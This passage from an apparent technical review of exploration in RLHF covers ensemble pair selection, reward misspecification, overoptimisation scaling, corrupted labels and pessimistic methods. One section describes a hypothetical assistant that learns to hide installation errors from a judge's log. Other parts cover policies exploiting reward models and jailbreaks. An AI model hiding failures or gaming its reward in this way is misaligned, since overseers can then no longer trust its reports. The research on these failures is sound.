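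The rule also avoids comparisons with an obvious winner. Suppose half the members predict 99% and the others 99.99%. Their reward gaps differ by 4.6, slightly more than in the 10% and 90% case, but the variance of their predictions is about 6,500 times smaller because the logistic function is nearly flat at gaps this large.

In one example, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the largest was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the choice depends on the meaning.

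Seeking information in this way differs from optimism. If the members agree that two responses are poor but disagree about which is worse, the rule may select the pair, whereas an optimistic learner would have no reason to try either. The rule can also only choose from responses that the policy writes. For 20,000 labels it chooses among 320,000 responses, so a kind of answer that the policy writes once in a million attempts has only about a 27% chance of appearing, unless training makes it more common. Asghari and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for the method.

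### The tenfold gain and its extrapolation

Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on active exploration reported two- to fivefold gains on a narrower range of prompts. Their own tenfold figure is relative to offline training, so it includes the effects of fresh responses, frequent updates and the nudge as well as the choice of pairs.

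The thousandfold gain in the paper's abstract is a projection. It comes from fitting the curve

w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rate w after n labels, separately for each algorithm, with a and b chosen to fit. The extended curves put information-directed exploration with a million labels level with offline RLHF with a billion. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the exponent b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. The new method's curve then has to hold for five times as many labels as there were training prompts, and the offline curve for 5,000 times as many.

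The formula assumes that both win rates approach 100%. Offline training may well level off before that, because its reward model learns only from the starting model's responses. In that case no number of offline labels would be enough, and the ratio would have no meaning. If the new method levelled off below 100%, the gain would be smaller.

The same simulator supplied the training labels and calculated the win rates. The final test used new prompts, but it still measured how quickly a policy learns to score well on this simulator. If the simulator has flaws that people would notice, a policy that exploits them gets a higher score. The simulator's choices also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, using a single reward function, whereas researchers and crowdworkers at Anthropic agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. No one appears to have tested the method with human raters yet.

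### Other tests of uncertainty

Some of the same researchers had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler set-up in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), where they updated the reward model but not the language model. Their best method, double Thompson sampling, draws two reward functions from the uncertainty model and asks for a comparison between the best response under each. It needed far fewer queries than the alternatives, and both the uncertainty estimate and the rule for using it mattered.

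Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from actively selecting response pairs. They trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, and compared choosing pairs at random with first picking the prompts to which the policy's responses varied most and then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. Win rates were about the same with several judges, including GPT-5, and active selection made each cycle of queries and updates take about 20 times as long. Active selection did help to prevent failures. With Gemma-2B, random selection lost an average of 10 to 12 percentage points on general benchmarks because some runs collapsed, while active selection lost almost nothing.

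The two papers disagree less than it seems, because the selection rule of Oh and colleagues doesn't measure uncertainty about the reward. A policy can vary its wording even when the reward model rates all versions as equally good with little uncertainty. A large gap in implied reward usually means that the policy already clearly favours one response. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues similarly object to choosing pairs by their score gap, because a model learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly. They instead select prompts by the estimated size of the training gradient, which cut computation to a third without loss of quality.

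*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends labelling pairs with nearly equal rewards rather than pairs with a large gap, and proves a bound on the number of labels this approach needs. Labels for such pairs are the most informative because the logistic function is steepest where the reward difference is zero. The ensemble rule would still skip a pair if all members agreed that its rewards were nearly equal.

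*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) comes closer to optimism. It also has an ensemble on top of a frozen language model, and it calculates an upper bound for each reward by adding a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation to its mean. This bound is an optimistic reward in the theory's sense, but the method uses its ensemble to choose data for labelling.

The evidence for uncertainty-based selection is weaker when people provide the labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests several methods on simulated control tasks, not on language models. With artificial labels, its own selection method matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks. With crowdsourced human labels, no method did better with active selection than with random selection, and none of the fitted reward models predicted the labels well. The paper's method assumes a single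 annotator, but the crowdsourced labels came from many. Christiano and colleagues also had mixed results in 2017 when they sent people the clips on which their reward models disagreed.

### Repeated feedback in products

Companies run the loop on real users, but the published accounts do not describe optimistic bonuses. At Meta, seven of the eight versions that Nie and colleagues released after the public launch increased use of the chat characters in week-long randomised tests. In a separate test, training on prompts from conversations with the latest model, rather than older versions, raised use per active user by 10.6%. Their published training loss has a reward term and a KL penalty but no exploration term. They favour prompts for which the reward model's scores vary widely between responses, but this variation does not measure the reward model's uncertainty, because it can be large even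 when the model is certain about every response.

In a product, unlike in a simulation, a bonus would expose real users to some responses that the system predicts are worse than its best known ones. Companies can spare users some of these responses by asking paid annotators to judge them instead, as Meta did for most of its reward signal.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a system used by Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor. The system turns users' reactions to Cursor's coding model into rewards, retrains the model and can release a new version about every five hours. In a randomised test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The short cycle keeps the data close to the current policy, which they say makes training easier and lowers the risk of overoptimisation.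 They do not mention an uncertainty estimate or a bonus.

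## When the human feedback or the reward model breaks the assumptions

In most of the language-model experiments so far, a fixed model supplied the preferences, so every label followed a single scoring rule, which may not be true of labels from people. The regret proof relies on the highest optimistic value being at least the best policy's true value, and this holds only while the true reward is in the confidence set. If the true reward lies outside the fitted class, or people's labels are systematically wrong about it, the set narrows around a wrong reward.

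### More labels, same mistake

Suppose the clothes-folding robot's reward model has one feature, the number of folds divided by ten, and scores a shirt as w times that feature. People give an unfolded shirt 0, a shirt with two neat folds 1, and a tight wad with ten folds 0.5. No w fits these scores, because two folds require w = 5 and ten folds require w = 0.5. The optimistic score is the feature times the highest plausible w, so ten folds score highest whenever that w is positive. The robot folds ten times, the labels narrow w down to 0.5, and the bonus shrinks as usual. However long the robot continues, it earns 0.5 less reward on every shirt than it would with two neat folds. Adding an equal number of labels for two folds would only raise the least-squares estimate of w to 0.67, and ten folds would still score highest.

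A greedy learner fails in the same way, so optimism does not cause the failure, but it no longer prevents it. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) proves that any algorithm with optimal regret for perfectly linear rewards must have regret proportional to T on some problems where only a few options deviate from the linear rule. The paper proposes testing for linearity and, if the test fails, estimating each option separately. That works for a short list of options but not for the responses of a language model.

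Small deviations do less damage. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) cites a regret bound of order √(dT) + ζT√d for an algorithm from 2020, where d is the number of features, T is the number of rounds, and ζ measures how far the true reward is from linear. With ten features and ζ = 0.01, the second term adds about 0.03 every round and exceeds the first after 10,000 rounds.

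*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) also points out that a badly wrong reward model can still lead to a good policy if its large errors are on options far worse than the best one. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) gives a condition for logarithmic regret, which is that the error on each option is less than half of that option's shortfall from the best one. The best option has no shortfall, so the model must score it exactly right. In the folding example, that requires w = 5. The model then overrates ten folds by 4.5, while the condition allows an error of less than 0.25.

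Human error can have the same effect even when the class contains the true reward. Suppose a short answer has a true reward of 1 and a long one 0.5, but every judge unwittingly adds 0.8 to the long answer for its length. The long answer then wins 57% of comparisons, whereas the true reward implies 38%. With the margin of 26 from the earlier example, the true reward drops out of the confidence set after about 330 comparisons, and further labels with the same bias push it further outside.

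A wrong link function distorts the size of rewards but not their order. Suppose people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, but the learner fits the plain Bradley-Terry model. Three outcomes have rewards of 1, 0 and −10, and people compare the good and the disastrous outcome with the middle one. The fitted rewards are 0.89, 0 and −2.94. The disaster's penalty shrinks this much because random answers let it win 5% of its comparisons. An action with a 90% chance of the good outcome and a 10% chance of disaster has a true expected reward of −0.1, but its fitted expected reward is 0.50, so the learner prefers it to the safe middle outcome.

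*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) studies the related problem of inferring rewards from demonstrations. It proves that arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Under an extra condition on how people choose, however, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. In the paper's experiments, more accurate models of people also led to more accurate rewards.

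Better models of people still have limits. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the standard approach "doubly-misspecified", because a reward function may fail to represent even one person's values, and a single one cannot represent many people who disagree.

### How overoptimisation grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy trains against an imperfect reward model. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the policies' scores under the gold model.

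The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants fitted separately to each method, it followed

d(a − b·d) when the policy keeps the best of n sampled responses,
d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The second curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. The best-of-n formula, fitted to values of n up to 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the policy could move further before its gold score fell. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

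A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and only had an effect similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can keep a policy from diverging too far, but a developer still has to know how much divergence to allow.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. VPO and XPO train the policy with a modified DPO loss, so they have no obvious protection against overoptimisation.

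### Whether refitting the reward helps

Gao and colleagues also calculated what repeated fitting should achieve. Suppose each of k rounds moves the policy a further distance d/k, and a and b stay the same. Adding up the rounds gives

d(a − b·log d + b·log k),

so refitting adds b·d·log k to the score. It reduces the damage from unfamiliar responses, which b represents, but not the loss from noise in the reward model, which lowers a.

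*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated fitting over four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Most variants had eight runs with different random seeds.

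After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence exceeded about 200. After four rounds, with the policy restarting from the reference model each time, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the newest 1,000 prompts was still much better than a single round. Both used the same amount of training data, so the improvement must come from fresher responses. Combining all the labels may have helped further partly because 1,000 comparisons is so little data, below the threshold of 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found.

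Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Continuing from the previous policy instead of restarting worked worst. These policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. As in the calculation by Gao and colleagues, each round started where the last one ended, but the calculation assumes short steps, and these rounds ran well past the peak. Starting from a mixture of the earlier starting point and the trained policy improved the average, but the worst runs still did badly.

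Wolf and colleagues explain why repeated fitting can fail to converge. A known theorem on retraining guarantees convergence if a small change in the reward model changes the policy's responses only a little. But with the penalty weight used in their experiments, β = 0.0001, a reward difference of 0.001 changes the relative odds of two responses 22,000-fold at the exact optimum.

Their gold model never changes and receives every response in full, so these results concern errors from scarce or outdated data, not errors by the judges. New labels are also essential. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a policy on whole conversations, so that a fixed reward model also received the policy's earlier replies. Many replies began with "Okay". The reward model could in principle have penalised this repetition, but the policy kept exploiting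 the same patterns as in single replies.

The evidence for reweighting old labels as a cheaper substitute for new ones is weaker than it first appears. In one summarisation test by Ackermann and colleagues, the win rate rose from 59.6% for standard training to 71.7% for their full method, but moving the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy, with the old reward model unchanged, gave 67.5% alone. The reweighting was also very slight, because they raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become e^100 times as likely counted at most about 10% more.

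### Low error on the data, high regret after training

A reward model can be very accurate on its training data and still produce a bad policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an error-regret mismatch, according to Lukas Fluri's summary on the forum LessWrong. The paper calls a data distribution safe if every reward model with average error below ε on it, relative to the range of the reward, leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit.

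Any distribution that gives every action some probability is safe for a small enough ε, but the required ε is proportional to the smallest of those probabilities. Suppose one bad response has reward 0, all others have reward 1, and the bad one makes up a millionth of the data. A reward model that scores the bad response at 1.37 and everything else correctly has an average error of only 1.4 millionths. Without a penalty, the best policy for this reward model always produces the bad response. If the reference model also produces it one time in a million, the best policy under a KL penalty of β = 0.02 still produces it 99% of the time.

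Choosing the data more carefully may not help. If there are more than 100 kinds of bad response that don't overlap, at least one of them makes up less than 1% of any dataset. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. It could answer them in a huge number of unusual styles, such as with an emoji in place of every space, and the reward model's training data may contain almost no refusals or answers in some of those styles. They offer this as a possible explanation for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

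This worst-case argument shows that a harmful reward model with low error exists, not that training is likely to find it. Fluri notes that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, but this is less reassuring for an optimistic algorithm, which by design gives high scores to responses that the data barely cover.

Collecting new data solves part of the problem. In the example, the new policy writes the bad response 99% of the time, so the next batch of labels exposes the error. The regret bounds rely on this, because they allow large mistakes as long as each one gives the learner new information. But the learner may have to make a separate mistake for every flaw that the reward model cannot predict from earlier ones. If each weekly update exposed only one of 1,000 such flaws, removing them all would take 19 years. The method also works only if the judges can recognise a bad response.

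### Judges who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies judges who see only part of an episode. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and the judge reads a log. The assistant can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log does not mention the software, the judge cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

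Suppose an installation succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 1, a visible failure −1 and a skipped installation 0. A hidden failure is worth −2, because failures are harder to repair when nobody knows about them. An attempt that shows errors is then worth 0.2 on average, and one that hides them is worth −0.2. Now suppose a judge who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and otherwise assumes the installation was skipped. The judge values the empty log at −0.2, and so values attempts that hide errors at 0.52 on average. A policy trained on this judge's labels therefore learns to hide errors. It would stop only if the judge thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 50%.

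Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best to the judge is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best has at least one of two faults. It has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. This difference equals the judge's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Compared with the truly best policy, the policy that looks best must therefore increase overestimates, which they call deceptive inflation, or reduce underestimates with a loss of true value, which they call overjustification. For example, an assistant overjustifies when it fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees.

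One could instead model what the judge sees and believes. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal action every time, while a version that knew the judge's beliefs found the best action in three of them. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. In practice nobody knows the judge's beliefs exactly, but Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in modelling them do little harm, as long as the labels would determine the reward if the beliefs were known exactly.

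The labels often do not determine the true reward. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the judge considers both equally likely, raising the reward of one by 10 and lowering that of the other by 10 changes no label. An optimistic learner that models the judge correctly therefore keeps all such rewards in its confidence set, including one that rates suppressing errors highly. It then suppresses errors, and the resulting labels never reduce the uncertainty. The true reward stays in the set, so the proof's first step holds, but a later step fails because it requires bonuses to shrink with use.

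### Corrupted labels

Careless or malicious labels are easier to handle if they are rare. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) fits the reward together with a correction for each label, and penalises the total size of the corrections. The penalty makes most corrections zero, and the labels with nonzero corrections are the suspected outliers.

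Each label shifts the reward in proportion to the model's prediction error, as in the one-label update described earlier. The correction absorbs part of that error, so the penalty weight caps the strength of the shift. With a weight of 0.3, a label to which the model gave a 5% chance shifts the reward with strength 0.3 instead of 0.95.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that this method recovers the true reward if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the total number of labels. This condition would hold if corrupted labels rose from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million, but not if they stayed at 5% of the total. If annotators share a preference for long answers, it affects nearly every comparison rather than a few outliers, so the method would learn it as part of the reward.

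*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, 2024) studies data collected in advance, a fixed fraction of which may be corrupt. The corruption can come from an attacker who flips labels or alters the features of trajectories. The algorithm builds a confidence set that accounts for the corruption, then chooses the policy whose worst plausible reward is highest.

### Pessimism

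This principle, pessimism, subtracts uncertainty from the estimated reward instead of adding it. In the earlier example, people had called trajectory A good 12 times out of 20 and had labelled trajectory B only once, as bad. The pessimistic totals are 0.60 − 0.22 = 0.38 for A and 0 − 1.00 = −1.00 for B, so the learner picks A. It will never discover that B is better, but if no more labels are coming, it could not learn anything from trying B.

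Optimism and pessimism need different data. Let b(π) bound the error in the estimated value of policy π. If an optimistic learner runs policy π_t in a round, its shortfall is at most 2b(π_t), and running π_t yields the labels that reduce b(π_t). The true value of a pessimistic learner's policy is at least its pessimistic value, which is at least the pessimistic value of the best policy π⋆, so the learner's shortfall is at most 2b(π⋆). It therefore needs data only on good behaviour, and it will not favour the millionth-probability response from the error-regret example if b is large enough for policies that do.

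This makes pessimism the natural choice when the data are fixed or a mistake would do more harm than the information would do good. But pessimism does not correct for a false assumption. The robot with one feature still folds ten times under the lowest plausible w, and a confidence set built from labels biased towards length still excludes the true reward.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply pessimism to language models. They compute uncertainty from a design matrix of the reward model's last-layer features, which is much cheaper than keeping several reward models in memory. If g is the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of a set of acceptable reference responses, the policy maximises its estimated advantage over the references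 minus

c·√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

and the usual KL penalty. M is the design matrix and c sets the width of the confidence set. The references prevent excessive caution, because uncertainty that affects them and the policy's responses equally cancels out.

Subtracting a separate penalty for every response would be more pessimistic. In the earlier example with two opposite reward functions, the policy that produces A and B equally often is worth one half under either function, but separate penalties would value it at 0. Zhang, Ton and colleagues report less overoptimisation and better results in evaluations that involved people, although their uncertainty formula assumes an infinitely wide network.

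Several reward models can serve the same purpose. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines them with conservative optimisation. In their repeated experiments, Wolf and colleagues took the lowest score from all the rounds' reward models. This came close to the best method by the fourth round, but only with the larger reward models.

### Worst-case rewards with new data

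A pessimistic learner that collects its own labels can get stuck, as with trajectory B. Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, avoids this by giving the two jobs to different policies. In each round:

1. An exploring policy maximises the uncertainty of its comparison with the latest main policy, and a judge compares one response from each.
2. The algorithm updates the confidence set B_t of reward functions.
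3. The new main policy maximises its worst-case gain over the old one, that is, the minimum over r in B_t of V_r(π) − V_r(π_{t−1}), where V_r is the value under reward r.

Keeping the old policy would give a gain of 0, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one under every plausible reward, including the true reward if the set contains it. For rewards linear in d features, Jia proves regret of order κd√T, the same order as for optimistic methods. The bound still contains the curvature constant κ and assumes realisability.

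The version for language models replaces the confidence set with a reward model trained against the policy while fitting the labels. Over 300 rounds of 32 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, it raised LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks from 48.4% to 57.1%, compared with 50.8% for online DPO. With Qwen2-7B, it reached 71.8%, compared with 67.6% for the best online baseline. Removing the worst-case objective reduced performance more than removing the exploring policy. These benchmarks have known answers, so the results do not show whether the method reduces overoptimisation of human preferences.

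The regret bound covers only the main policy. The exploring policy is chosen without using the estimated reward, so it may repeat clearly poor behaviour as long as the comparison is uncertain. *Dueling RL* avoids this by discarding policies that the data have already ruled out, and Xiong and colleagues limit how far their exploring policy can move. Jia's algorithm has no such limit, and the regret of its exploring policy can grow in proportion to T.

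### The price of trying things

An optimistic learner tries actions because their effects are uncertain. Regret measures the consequences as a bounded loss of reward, and each episode starts afresh whatever happened in the last one. In the two-trajectory example, the learner could get the worst possible outcome in 566 of 10,000 rounds and still satisfy the regret bound of 566. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a crumpled shirt, but not if the robot can injure someone.

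The assumed range R_max makes this worse. A disaster a thousand times worse than a crumpled shirt either requires a range so wide that the bounds become useless, or counts as no worse than the bottom of the scale. In the example with random answers, the fit also made a disaster look less than a third as bad as it was. The learner would then underestimate the harm of trying a risky action, even after people had judged its outcomes many times.

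Paid judges can read exploratory text in place of users, but this does not help when an assistant installs software, because the assistant changes the computer before anyone reads the log, and labelling the action afterwards cannot undo it. Such an assistant needs to explore on a test machine or under limits on its actions that do not depend on the learned reward.
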